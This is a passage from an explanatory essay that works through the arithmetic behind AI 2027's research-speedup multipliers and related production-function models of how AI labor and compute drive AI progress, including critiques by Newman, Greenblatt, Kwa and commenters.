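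For the coder, the middle values of the five ranges multiply to 5.8. The list leaves out some factors. Superhuman coders could also build better training environments and help a little with choosing experiments, which would raise the figure, but unknown bottlenecks would lower it. After considering these factors, Kokotajlo and Lifland chose 5 and stressed that it was "just a guess" that could be far off in either direction.

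The middle values for the researcher multiply to about 74, and multiplying that by the coder's 5 gives about 370. AI 2027's simulation, which draws values from each full range, gave 417. AI 2027 set that result aside, explaining that it "feels too high".

A better reason is that some of the factors overlap. Suppose bugs ruin 40% of a company's experiments. If AI workers prevent all the bugs, the company gets 1.67 times as many useful results from its chips. If they instead stop every ruined experiment as soon as it starts, it also gets 1.67 times as many. Doing both still gives 1.67, but multiplying the two factors gives 2.8.

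Forethought's interviews show the same pattern. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied each interviewee's estimates for separate improvements, such as bug-free or smaller experiments, and got an average of 14. The interviewees' direct estimates of the overall speedup averaged only about 5. The superhuman coder's multiplier of 5 has the same problem, because it comes from the same kind of list. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the implausible result for the researcher as a reason the coder's multiplier might be lower.

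### From thirtyfold speed to 26

Kokotajlo and Lifland start the poll-based estimate by imagining a simpler company that replaces every researcher and engineer with a digital copy that works 30 times as fast. The chips don't speed up, so for each hour of work the copies experience, the company has a thirtieth of the compute it had before. If the copies needed no compute, progress would be 30 times as fast. The estimate depends on how much of that speedup they lose because compute is scarce.

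The Slack poll suggests that people with a tenth of their compute work at 0.6 times their usual pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 0.4, because they thought researchers at leading AI companies depend more on compute than the people in the poll. They then extended the figure from a tenfold cut to a thirtyfold one:

pace with a thirtieth of the compute = 0.4^(log 30 / log 10)

The exponent is about 1.48, because a thirtyfold cut equals 1.48 successive tenfold cuts. AI 2027 gives the result as 0.22, which makes the multiplier about 7 (30 × 0.22). But the formula gives 0.26, so the multiplier should be about 8. Correcting the error raises the final estimate only from 26 to 28.

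The choice of 0.4 makes a much bigger difference. With the polled 0.6, the pace would be 0.47 and the multiplier about 14. Lowering the figure was reasonable, partly because the poll reached the wrong people. Also, a single researcher who loses compute can still use the models and methods that everyone else's compute produces, but if a whole company loses compute, its staff have fewer of these to use. However, no data supports 0.4 in particular.

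The poll also leaves out the length of experiments. A researcher with a tenth of the chips can still start a small experiment in the evening and read the result in the morning. For a copy working 30 times as fast, waiting for an eight-hour run is like waiting six 40-hour working weeks. These waits would push the multiplier down, and extra chips would shorten them only if the company could split the run among them. When the team published its replacement model in December 2025, Kokotajlo listed such limits on serial speed among the things he still wanted to think through.

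On the other hand, AI workers don't sleep or take breaks. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought of this only after making the estimate, and they say it arguably makes the copies 60 or 100 times as fast as people. Their formula would then give about 12 or 16. Lifland would raise the 7 to about 10. Kokotajlo would keep it, because round-the-clock work is less valuable than faster thinking, and because the poll asked about a tenfold cut in compute and is weak evidence about a hundredfold one.

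#### More workers and better workers

Next, Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose there are 30 times as many workers, which they think would make progress about 3 times as fast, with a 90% range of 1.5 to 6. The extra workers could watch every experiment and stop it once a different one looked more useful. They could also think much longer about each design and pursue work that needs little compute, such as theory.

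The 3 comes from brainstorming, but it fits the team's later assumptions. In a note to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, Kokotajlo treats multiplying the number of coders as equivalent to speeding them up by roughly the square root of that multiple. By that rule, having 30 times as many workers is equivalent to making them about 5.5 times as fast, which the compute formula with 0.4 converts into 2.8-fold progress. This agreement isn't independent support for the 3, because the square root is also largely a judgment.

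The calculation so far assumes that the automated workers are as good as the employees they replaced, but superhuman AI researchers are all as good as the best employee. The staff poll gave a factor of 6.25 between a company where everyone is at the median and one where everyone is as good as the best. A real company already has some excellent people, so Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it is halfway between the two in multiplicative terms and take the square root of 6.25, which is 2.5.

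This assumption may be too generous. The best researchers at a company often decide what the others work on, so the company may already benefit from much of their research taste. One commenter on the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* raised this objection to how it averages taste across individual researchers. If a company is already three-quarters of the way to the all-best version, the remaining gain is about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

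It is also unclear whether the figure should include engineering skill. For stages beyond the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland use only the 3.25 for research taste, because they expect engineering to matter less by then. That argument already applies to some extent at this step, because AI coders are abundant. Using only research taste here would give a factor of 1.8, the square root of 3.25, and reduce the final estimate from 26 to 18.

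Finally, AI 2027 lowers the estimate to account for lost diversity, because copies of one AI may all overlook a mistake that a human colleague would notice. The forecasters "wildly guess" that this multiplies progress by between 0.25 and 0.95, although the lower end is 0.28 elsewhere in the forecast. The geometric mean of 0.25 and 0.95 is about 0.49, which roughly halves the result. Multiplying the four factors, 7 × 3 × 2.5 × 0.49, gives about 26.

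The next table keeps the later steps fixed and changes only the answer to the compute question.

| Pace with a tenth of the compute | Where the figure comes from | Multiplier from 30-fold speed | Final estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Lowest answer on Slack | 2.8 | 10 |
| 0.4 | Kokotajlo and Lifland's judgment | 7.8 | 28 |
| 0.5 | Slack median without the theory answer | 10.8 | 39 |
| 0.6 | Slack median | 14.1 | 52 |

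### From the interviews to 24

The third estimate has fewer steps. Kokotajlo and Lifland average the answers from the Forethought interviews on a logarithmic scale, which gives about 5. The logarithmic scale limits the influence of the one answer of 20, but without that answer, the average of the answers for the shortest spans would be 3.5, close to the median of 3.3 for all five.

Kokotajlo and Lifland double this multiplier to 10 to convert it from overall progress to software progress. Doubling is a shortcut that works best for large multipliers. The exact conversion gives 9 with their even split between software and compute, and 7 with Greenblatt's split.

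AI 2027 then multiplies by 2.5, as before, because superhuman AI researchers are better than the average employee. The product is 25, and its simulation gives 24. The same calculation gives 14 with the median interview answer of 3.3 and the exact conversion for an even split.

### What the agreement between 26 and 24 is worth

Both estimates include the same factor of 2.5, which came from eight people. An error in that factor would shift both estimates by the same proportion, so their agreement isn't evidence that 2.5 is right. Using research taste alone, for example, lowers both to about 18.

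Kokotajlo and Lifland also lower the poll-based estimate to account for a loss of diversity, but not the interview-based one. The interview-based estimate should be lowered too, because the company in Forethought's scenario copies every employee and so keeps the variety of its staff, while superhuman AI researchers would mostly be copies of one another. With the same adjustment, the interview-based estimate would be about 12.

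We can compare the two more directly partway through the poll-based calculation. Once the workers are faster and more numerous, but before their quality or variety changes, the calculation describes the same company as Forethought's scenario. Its multiplier for software is then 7 × 3 = 21, while the interviewees' answers, converted to software, give 10.

A factor of two is a small disagreement for numbers this uncertain, so the polls and interviews don't support 25 over 12 or 50. For people who share the assumptions behind them, they support a multiplier in the tens or just below.

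In a comment on a critique of AI 2027, Lifland wrote that the multipliers were "heavily informed by surveys" of researchers at leading companies. He added that a newer survey with more respondents had given similar results, though it was done more quickly and may have involved more confusion about definitions. The team had not yet published the newer survey, so readers could not check how similar the results were or whether the questions were the same.

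### Beyond the best human researcher

AI 2027 has two further levels of ability. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is far better than the best human at AI research, and an *artificial superintelligence* is far better than the best human at every cognitive task. Kokotajlo and Lifland give them multipliers of 250 and 2,000, both building on the 25.

AI 2027 defines the superintelligent researcher as an AI that is better than the company's best researcher by twice the gap between the best researcher and the median one. In the staff poll, the estimated value of one median-to-best gap in research taste was 3.25. Two such gaps give 3.25 × 3.25, or about 10, and multiplying that by the earlier 25 gives 250. With the poll's figure for all skills, 6.25, two gaps would have given 39 and the multiplier would have been nearly 1,000.

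AI 2027 reaches its multiplier of 2,000 for superintelligence less formally. It estimates that the gap between the superintelligent researcher and superintelligence is 1.25 times as large as the previous gap. The previous gap raised the multiplier by a factor of 10, so this one would raise it by 10^1.25, or about 18. AI 2027 reduces this factor to 8 because it expects each further improvement in ability to be harder, and 8 × 250 is 2,000.

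This extends a poll about human researchers to AIs that no respondent has encountered. Kokotajlo and Lifland argue that research taste varies a great deal even within leading companies, with no sign of levelling off near the top, so it would be a coincidence if the best living researcher were close to the limit. A much larger human population would probably include someone better, and AI designs can vary in more ways than human brains. They think an AI at the limits of intelligence could choose experiments at least 1,000 times as well as the best people, but they compare themselves to a caveman wading into the sea and wondering how deep it gets miles from shore.

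The argument makes a low ceiling unlikely, but it doesn't show that each step up is worth another factor of 3.25. The later *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* makes a similar assumption. In a discussion of it, a commenter had no idea whether someone nine standard deviations above the median would have ideas 50 times as good. Someone replied by citing a survey of 12 people, but advised taking the result "with a huge grain of salt". The answers suggested that each standard deviation adds about as much taste near the top of the human range as lower down, but the survey didn't cover anything beyond that range.

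#### The objection from tasks that AI can't speed up

Steve Newman, who writes about AI and has never worked at an AI company, published the most detailed criticism of these large multipliers in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (2025). He points out that besides running experiments, people improving a model collect and clean data, design evaluations and manage training runs, and that some of this work will be harder to automate than the rest. He calls a 2,000-fold speedup "pricing to perfection" because it leaves almost no room for any task to lag behind.

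In the comments he gives an example with 200 activities. AI becomes superhuman at 190 of them but gives little help with the other ten, which make up at least 1% of the work. Even if the 190 took no time, progress could be at most 100 times as fast.

Greenblatt replied that this misreads the definitions. A superhuman AI researcher has to replace the best human researchers at the whole job while working 30 times as fast. Even if the AI is no better than a person at the ten difficult activities, it does them 30 times as fast, so the limit rises from 100 to 3,000. He concluded that only a shortage of compute could hold the multiplier down, and that the important question is to what extent better research taste could make up for that shortage. He thought much better taste and flawless execution might make a fixed amount of compute more than 100 times as useful.

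Newman largely accepted this. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, he withdrew the claim that lagging tasks would limit progress after each level of AI arrives. He had taken "AI researcher" to mean someone with that job title, while AI 2027 uses it for nearly everything that goes into improving a model. But the broad definition also makes such an AI harder to build, so he thought it might take longer to arrive. He still found the largest speedups hard to believe, since even a minor shortage of compute or data could prevent a 2,000-fold speedup. He acknowledged that his intuition might be wrong.

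The exchange shifts the disagreement from the size of the multiplier to when the AI will arrive. An AI defined as having no weak spots will speed up research a great deal once it exists. An AI with a few weak spots could be available years earlier, but the 25-fold multiplier doesn't apply to it.

### From multipliers to months

Kokotajlo and Lifland turn the multipliers into dates by applying them to their estimates of how long each step would take unaided researchers with a fixed supply of compute. For the step from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher, their median estimate is four years, with an 80% range of 1.5 to 10 years. These figures leave out the 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is also a superhuman researcher.

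The multiplier is 5 at the start of the step and 25 at the end. In between, it rises by the same percentage for each equal share of the work. If H is the number of human-only years, and the multiplier rises from a to b, then

calendar years = (H / a) × (1 − a/b) / ln(b/a)

For four human-only years this gives 0.8 × 0.8 / 1.61, or about 0.4 years, the same as a constant multiplier of 10 would give. This multiplier is below the midpoint of 5 and 25 because the early work, when the multiplier is low, takes most of the time. The 15% chance of no delay lowers the median human-only time to about 3.4 years and the calendar time to 0.34 years, or four months. Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation gives a median of 0.3 years.

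The formula also reproduces AI 2027's medians for the next two steps. AI 2027 estimates that getting from the superhuman to the superintelligent researcher would take humans alone 19 years, but only 0.3 years with AI as the multiplier rises from 25 to 250. The last step, to superintelligence, would take people 95 years and the AI 0.16 years. In total, about 117 years of human research would take less than ten months. AI 2027's simulation gives a median of about a year for the whole sequence, because the medians of separate steps don't necessarily add up to the median of the total.

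The following table shows how this result changes when the 25 is replaced with 12, from the interview-based estimate with less diversity, or with 52, from the unadjusted Slack poll. The two later multipliers change in proportion.

| Multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher | Coder to researcher | Researcher to superintelligent researcher | Superintelligent researcher to superintelligence | Sum |
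|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5.4 months | 7.4 months | 4.0 months | 17 months |
| 25 | 4.0 months | 3.6 months | 1.9 months | 9.5 months |
| 52 | 3.1 months | 1.7 months | 0.9 months | 6 months |

The first step changes little, because it depends heavily on the superhuman coder's multiplier of 5. If that multiplier were 3, the first step would take 5.6 months even if the 25 stayed the same. The later steps change more, but superintelligence still arrives within a year and a half in all three cases, so halving the 25 doesn't change the conclusion if the rest of the calculation is right.

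The human-only times are far more uncertain. The first step's range of 1.5 to 10 human-only years translates to between about two months and a year of calendar time. To estimate the second step, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that ten years' worth of research leads to an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and that five more lead to the superhuman one. Those five years increase the total stock of research by half. They suppose that the second step is twice as hard, so the stock has to grow by half twice more, from 15 years to about 34, which takes 19 years. If the superhuman researcher took ten more years instead of five, the same reasoning would give 60 years for the second step, and its calendar time would rise from under four months to about eleven. Their 80% range is 2.3 to 380 human-only years for this step and 2.4 to a million for the last.

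In August 2026, on the AXRP podcast episode *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland called the human-only years the method's biggest weakness, because it is hard to know how to ask anyone about them. Researchers can compare their own work with and without more compute, or a strong colleague with an average one, but they have no experience of working for 19 years on a fixed supply of chips to improve an AI that is already better than they are. Kokotajlo supplied some of these figures, and Lifland roughly extrapolated from them to the later steps.

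Kokotajlo and Lifland also printed slower forecasts from four professional forecasters at FutureSearch, a forecasting company, but kept their own. The forecasters' combined median for the first step was 0.55 years, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3. For the second step, three of the forecasters gave a combined median of one year, more than three times as long as Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimate.

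The published date ranges are too narrow because the simulation varies the human-only years but fixes the multipliers, whose 90% ranges of 8 to 139 and 5 to 112 therefore don't affect the dates. Kokotajlo and Lifland list this as a limitation and say they ran out of time to model it. They also left out growth in compute, which would speed up progress. They didn't each estimate every parameter independently, and the result is closer to Kokotajlo's view than to Lifland's.

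Newman argues more generally that although Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate some quantities in more than one way, much of the forecast is a chain of guesses, each depending on the one before. We should therefore be much less confident in the final date than in any single guess. Newman found the forecast forthright and useful as a framework, but too weak to change his expectations much. Lifland replied that, despite its flaws, it was better than any evidence or intuition he had relied on before.

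Greenblatt thought the multipliers were too high and the human-only times somewhat too long. The two errors partly cancel, and he expected progress to be somewhat slower than in AI 2027, with a substantial chance that it would be much slower. The team's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, which replaced the calculation in December 2025, also has a slower median takeoff, but gives a 38% probability to one at least as fast as the old median. A later update from the AI Futures Project makes very fast takeoffs even less likely, because it includes the training a company must do before it can benefit from better software.

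## Models and thought experiments that link labor to progress

AI 2027's forecasters chose a separate multiplier for each level of AI. A *production function* instead gives the pace of research for any combination of labor and experiment compute, so one formula can cover both today's coding assistants and a fully automated company. To write one, a forecaster has to decide how well extra labor can make up for scarce compute, which is the question Forethought's interviewees disagreed on most.

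### A formula with two exponents

In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt starts from a case that seems easy. If everyone at a company worked X times as fast and the company also had X times the experiment compute, software research would go X times as fast. It is harder to say what happens when only the labor speeds up. His best guess is

pace of software progress = (serial labor acceleration)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

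Both inputs equal 1 for a company without AI help. The formula is a Cobb-Douglas function with exponents that add up to 1, so multiplying both inputs by X also multiplies the pace by X. Doubling labor alone multiplies the pace by 2^0.55, or about 1.46, however much labor the company already has.

If labor speeds up fourfold and compute stays the same, software progress goes 4^0.55, or about 2.15, times as fast. Greenblatt attributes two-thirds of overall progress to software and one-third to training compute, so overall progress goes (2/3 × 2.15) + 1/3, or about 1.75, times as fast.

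Greenblatt is unsure of the exponents and finds 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible for labor. They change the result a good deal.

| Labor exponent | Software progress with fourfold labor | Overall progress with fourfold labor | Labor acceleration that doubles overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.3 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 2.15 | 1.75 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.6 | 2.1 | 3.7 |

With an exponent of 0.7, quadrupling labor would more than double AI progress. With an exponent of 0.3, the staff would have to work 21 times as fast.

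AI 2027's poll-based estimate implies an exponent of this kind, although Kokotajlo and Lifland don't present it as one. They assume that a tenth of the compute would cut the pace to 0.4, which implies an exponent of 0.4 for compute and 0.6 for labor. If labor is thirty times as fast, Greenblatt's exponents give a multiplier of 6.5, and theirs give about 8. The median answer in the Slack poll, 0.6 times the usual pace, implies a labor exponent of 0.78, and the lowest answer, 0.2, implies 0.3. The six respondents' answers therefore imply a wider range of exponents than Greenblatt considers plausible.

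METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), by Kwa, also uses a Cobb-Douglas function, but gives labor only 12% to 35% of the weight. Most of the difference from Greenblatt's range of 0.3 to 0.7 seems to come from what each formula counts as labor. Greenblatt's uses the speed of the staff, while Kwa's uses the number of workers. If a hundred times as many workers are worth about as much as a tenfold increase in speed, as the AI 2027 team assumes for coding, then an exponent of 0.55 for speed is equivalent to about 0.28 for the number of workers. Greenblatt's range becomes 0.15 to 0.35, close to Kwa's. Kwa calls his values educated guesses based on other forecasting models and on asking around, so the match adds little evidence.

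The labor share matters most when compute is fixed, as it is in the definition of the progress multiplier. Kwa found that the share had only a modest effect on his model's estimate of when AI will automate 99% of AI research, because labor and compute both grow quickly in the model, and progress is fast whichever has more weight.

At the extreme, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experiment compute as the only input to algorithmic progress. This in effect gives labor an exponent of zero, so a company with 900 times the labor would progress no faster. The paper defends the assumption as plausible if compute is the main bottleneck, and as a way to simplify the mathematics.

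### How much labor would double AI progress

Anthropic's estimate of the productivity gain needed to double overall progress is far higher than Greenblatt's. In the document that accompanied Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that a staff survey suggested a fourfold gain. It estimated that doubling overall progress would require uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than it observed, or about fortyfold. Greenblatt's formula gives 5.3, and he understands the AI 2027 team's newer model to give about 8.

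If "uplift" means serial labor acceleration, these figures are hard to reconcile. With Greenblatt's exponents, staff working 40 times as fast would speed up software progress 7.6-fold and overall progress 5.4-fold. For a 40-fold speedup in labor to only double the pace of overall progress, the labor exponent would have to be about 0.25, slightly below the lowest value he finds plausible.

The gap nearly vanishes if Anthropic's figure means parallel acceleration. By the square-root rule, a workforce 40 times as large contributes about as much as one that works 6.3 times as fast, which falls between Greenblatt's 5.3 and 8. But the observed fourfold gain would then equal only a doubling of speed, and overall progress would be about 1.3 times as fast. Greenblatt suggests another explanation, that the survey mostly captured employees' general impressions, in which case 40 is a rough rating. Anthropic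 hadn't published the reasoning behind its estimate, and Greenblatt asked the company to publish it or let outsiders review it.

### When extra labor stops helping

A Cobb-Douglas function sets no upper limit on how much additional labor can speed up progress. With an exponent of 0.55, a millionfold increase in labor would make software progress about 2,000 times as fast on the same chips. Greenblatt trusts his formula only for increases of less than about thirtyfold, and Forethought's scenario goes well beyond that.

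Forecasters who want a ceiling use a function with *constant elasticity of substitution*, or CES:

pace = (a × compute^ρ + (1 − a) × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here a is the weight of compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. When ρ is negative, a large amount of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of the other. In that case, as labor grows without limit, labor^ρ approaches zero and the pace levels off at a^(1/ρ).

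The table shows the pace with fixed compute and equal weights for the two inputs.

| Labor acceleration | ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.15 | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 30 | 5.5 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 13 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 102 | 5.7 | 2.0 |

The choice of ρ makes little difference for a fourfold acceleration but an enormous difference for the automated company. Forecasters will therefore learn little about which column is right by measuring today's modest speedups.

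The column for −0.4 uses an estimate by Oberfield and Raval (2014), discussed in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, of how easily labor and capital replace each other in US manufacturing. If the same value held for AI research, AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now. Nobody has a good estimate for AI research, and there is no particular reason to expect the value to match manufacturing's.

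Kwa asked Lifland why the AI 2027 team's newer model, which has a median ρ of −0.15, didn't simply use Cobb-Douglas. Lifland answered that under Cobb-Douglas a fixed staff with infinite compute would make infinite progress, which he found implausible. Kwa found this less implausible. He thought a company with infinite compute might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, and could then take months to develop algorithms that would take humans billions of years with current compute. He also expected the ratio of labor to compute to change by only 10 to 100 times in the period he was modelling, too little for the choice of model to affect his results much.

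#### Amdahl's law

The last column, with ρ at −1, is Amdahl's law. It fits when the steps of a project and their order stay the same, but a company with much faster staff would probably change them. An employee who spends half the day writing code and half waiting for training runs would get about 1.8 times as much done if she coded ten times as fast and otherwise worked as before. But she would have good reason to reorganise her work to wait less, for instance by running more small tests or thinking longer about which large ones she needs. The more she can do this, the further ρ moves from −1 towards zero.

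Amdahl's law also applies to tasks that AI can't do. The limit is strict in Kwa's model because people do only those tasks, and extra work on one task can't make up for neglecting another. If AI instantly does a share f of the tasks and people move to the rest, the company has the equivalent of 1/(1 − f) times its staff. Automating 90% of the tasks is equivalent to having ten times the staff, and automating 99% is equivalent to having a hundred times. With Kwa's labor shares and exponents that add up to 1, having a hundred times the staff makes software progress only 1.7 to 5 times as fast at constant compute.

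The AI 2027 team allows tasks to replace each other slightly, with a ρ of −2 between coding tasks. If automated tasks took no time, automating 90% of the work would then be like having 32 times as many coders, compared with ten times if tasks couldn't replace each other at all.

Greenblatt replied to Newman that a superhuman AI researcher by definition has no such tasks left. That reply doesn't apply to the years before that AI exists, when Kwa's formula is more relevant.

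### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which replaced AI 2027's calculation, combines these pieces. Kwa counts 33 parameters in it, compared with eight in his own model. It differs from the formulas above mainly by separating coding from research taste.

1. As AI improves, it automates a growing share of coding tasks, and human coders move to the others.
2. The model converts the total amount of coding labor into an equivalent speed, roughly by taking the square root.
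3. A CES function combines coding speed with experiment compute to give the number of experiments the company can run.
4. The model multiplies this by research taste to get *research effort*, which is roughly the number of experiments adjusted for how good they are.
5. Research effort adds up over time and makes software more efficient. More efficient software and larger training runs produce a better AI, which has better taste and can do more of the coding.

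In the third step, compute limits the gains from faster coding. On AXRP, Lifland recalled that unlimited coding labor would make software research about 15 times as fast. With ρ at −0.15, a ceiling of 15 implies that compute has about two-thirds of the weight and that research approaches the ceiling extremely slowly. Multiplying coding speed by 10 doubles research speed, multiplying it by 100 makes research 3.4 times as fast, and even multiplying it by a million makes research only 10 times as fast. AI 2027's guess for a hundredfold increase in coding speed was that research would go 5 times as fast. The ceiling is very uncertain, with a 90% range from 2 to 201.

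Taste has no such limit in the model, short of the limits of intelligence. Lifland describes it as a multiplier on experiment compute, so a company with five times better taste gets five times as much value from the same chips. The team therefore thinks a very fast takeoff would come mostly from taste.

In the model, a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has 3.7 times the taste of the median one. A company would slightly more than triple its average taste by replacing its whole research staff with AIs at that level. If coding also became a hundred times as fast, research effort would rise about elevenfold. This rough estimate is less than half of AI 2027's multiplier of 25, partly because the model has no term for the number of researchers or how long they can think. In the model, thirty copies of a scientist who only chooses experiments would be worth no more than one, which seems too pessimistic.

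#### Multipliers that fade

All these formulas give the pace of research at one moment. They don't show how long that pace can last as each improvement makes the next one harder to find. In an extreme example from Lifland, an AI that would make today's research a million times as fast would achieve very little if software were already close to its theoretical limit.

AI 2027's forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive assumed that an AI that doubled the pace of research would keep it doubled forever. In the newer model's median case, making software ten times as efficient requires roughly doubling all the research effort accumulated so far. After that, constant effort produces half the earlier growth rate, which cancels the AI's speedup. The team fixed this mistake and also lowered its estimates of how much AI speeds up research before it fully automates coding. Together, these changes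 moved the forecast arrival back by about two years. Adding experiment compute, which the old forecast had left out, moved it back another year.

The mistake didn't affect AI 2027's forecast for the period after the superhuman coder. For that period, the forecasters multiplied human and AI research at the same stage, and their estimates of how many years humans would need without AI already accounted for research getting harder.

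Whether automated research accelerates depends on how quickly the AI's taste improves relative to this growing difficulty. In the median case, a tenfold gain in software efficiency makes the AI's taste about 1.8 times as good but requires about 2.1 times as much accumulated research. Taste alone therefore can't sustain an acceleration, and each doubling of the AI's contribution takes about 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the team's simulations, however, each doubling takes less time than the last. More compute and better coding also help, so takeoff can be quick even when taste doesn't improve fast enough to sustain an acceleration.

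#### Where the numbers come from

The formulas are precise, but several of their most important inputs come from the same kind of question that AI 2027's forecasters asked. The team used surveys of researchers to estimate how much a tenfold cut in experiment compute would slow them, and how much better the best researcher's taste is than the median researcher's. The ceiling of 15 is based on judgment, because nobody has worked with unlimited coding labor.

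The newer model's judgment about compute is nearly the same as AI 2027's. In the newer model, ten times the experiment compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, the inverse of AI 2027's figure of 0.4 for a tenth of the compute. In both of AI 2027's compute polls, the typical respondent expected a smaller gain.

To estimate how quickly AI's taste will improve, the team looked at how fast AIs had passed through the human range of ability in other areas. Lifland told AXRP that nobody had publicly studied this for taste itself, and suggested testing how well AIs predict the results of experiments. The AI Futures Project says that only some of its parameters have empirical support and that the rest are "intuitive guesses".

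### The slow-company argument

People have little feel for a workforce 50 times faster than today's, but they may find it easier to imagine one 50 times slower. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland use this contrast to estimate the effect of automation. They compare three imaginary companies with the same total compute, measured in years of work by an H100, an Nvidia AI chip.

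| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | All at the median of today's leading companies | Like today's leading companies after rapid hiring | All at the level of the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

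NormalCorp is a future leading AI company. AutomatedCorp represents the same company after it has fully automated its research, with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a human. They experience 50 years in one calendar year, so the table gives them 50 years and a fiftieth of the chips. SlowCorp's staff, by contrast, are so slow that a year feels like a week to them.

Greenblatt, the main author, guesses that NormalCorp would match SlowCorp's entire progress in at most a tenth of its year. SlowCorp has a fiftieth of the time, a fifth of the staff and no outstanding researchers, and its vast supply of chips wouldn't make up for this. The step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp resembles the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp, so if the first makes research at least ten times as fast, the second should do about the same. His best guess is that the second step makes research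 20 times as fast.

The guess of 20 fits the formula he later published. Greenblatt and Lifland use a milder penalty for parallel work at small companies than at large ones, so a fivefold difference in staff at the small end and a fiftyfold difference at the large end are each equivalent to roughly a threefold difference in speed. Combined with the fiftyfold difference in time, each step changes labor by a factor of about 160. With an exponent of 0.55, that makes research about 16 times as fast, before any gain from better staff. Exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 would give 5 and 35. However, a factor of 160 is far outside the range in which Greenblatt trusts the formula.

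The comparison also leaves out the compute needed to run the AI workers. Greenblatt and Lifland assume these workers would use a fifth of the company's chips, but give AutomatedCorp as much compute for research as the other two companies. With an exponent of 0.45 for compute, losing a fifth of it would slow research by only about 10%.

Greenblatt considers the size of this speedup one of the most important disagreements about automated research. If the speedup is more than 20x, he thinks the company would be unlikely to make less than three ordinary years' worth of overall AI progress in the first year, even as improvements become harder to find.

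#### Why losses might be larger than gains

The argument works only if adding labor helps about as much as removing it hurts. Greenblatt and Lifland consider several reasons it might not. A week is an awkwardly short time for research, since people need time to get started and to switch between tasks, so Greenblatt and Lifland suggest giving SlowCorp two weeks. For the same reason, 50 years might be more than 50 times as useful as one year, but they expect the effect to be stronger over short periods.

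Staff quality is also asymmetric. SlowCorp loses its best people, while AutomatedCorp keeps its best and brings everyone else up to their level. If a few exceptional researchers produce most of the progress, losing them slows research more than adding thousands like them speeds it up. A symmetric version would need to give AutomatedCorp researchers far better than any human, which Greenblatt and Lifland did not want to ask readers to imagine.

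A more general objection is that companies may already balance labor and compute sensibly. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water will harvest much less wheat, but a hundred times the usual water won't help much. The CES function shows how large this asymmetry could be. The next table applies it to a 160-fold change in labor in each direction, again with equal weights for labor and compute today.

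| | 160 times less labor | 160 times more labor |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 13 times slower | 13 times faster |
| ρ = −0.15 | 20 times slower | 8 times faster |
| ρ = −0.4 | 38 times slower | 4 times faster |

Someone who accepts the bottom row can agree that SlowCorp would be hopeless and still expect little from AutomatedCorp.

Greenblatt doubts that today's balance between labor and compute is special. Research compute grew by more than seven orders of magnitude in the 12 years after AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that started the current era of AI, and extra compute remained useful. Companies also can't hire people who think 50 times faster, so human speed could easily be well below the level at which more speed would stop helping.

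Greenblatt and Lifland also imagine aliens who are as slow as SlowCorp's staff. The aliens could ask how much they would gain by becoming as fast as we are, just as we ask about becoming faster still. If they assumed equal weights at their own starting point and a ρ of −0.4, they would expect only a fourfold speedup. If we use the same formula with equal weights at our starting point, the same step gives a 38-fold speedup. At least one side must be wrong about where the weights are equal. Without evidence that today's companies are near the point where extra labor stops helping, Greenblatt and Lifland think we should treat the two steps alike.

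AI 2027's polls give a little evidence that adding compute speeds up research less than removing it slows research down. The Slack respondents thought ten times the compute would make them 1.18 times as fast, while a tenth would slow them to 0.6 times their usual pace. If the gain mirrored the loss, ten times the compute would have made them 1.67 times as fast. This evidence is about compute, not labor, but a similar asymmetry for labor would mean that SlowCorp's slowdown overstates AutomatedCorp's speedup.

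But the same answers suggest that labor is the scarcer input. People who gain only 18% from ten times the chips are presumably short of time or ideas, and AutomatedCorp has plenty of both. A CES function that fits both answers has a ρ of about −0.6, a stronger limit than the estimate for manufacturing, but gives compute a weight of only 0.12. Under this function, unlimited labor would make research about 38 times as fast. With six respondents, that figure is only illustrative, but it shows why an asymmetric answer about compute doesn't have to mean a low ceiling on the speedup from labor.

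#### What commenters objected to

One commenter on *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* pointed out that SlowCorp has 625,000 chips per employee and couldn't do anything sensible with them in a week, which is too short even for an ordinary large training run. Today's methods suit today's ratio of people to chips, so if a company fell into SlowCorp's position overnight, much of its trouble would come from having the wrong methods. A SlowCorp that had always been short of labor would have automated more of its experiments long ago and learned to train models in a day. It would still be slower than NormalCorp, but the commenter couldn't tell by how much, and so got no intuition from the comparison.

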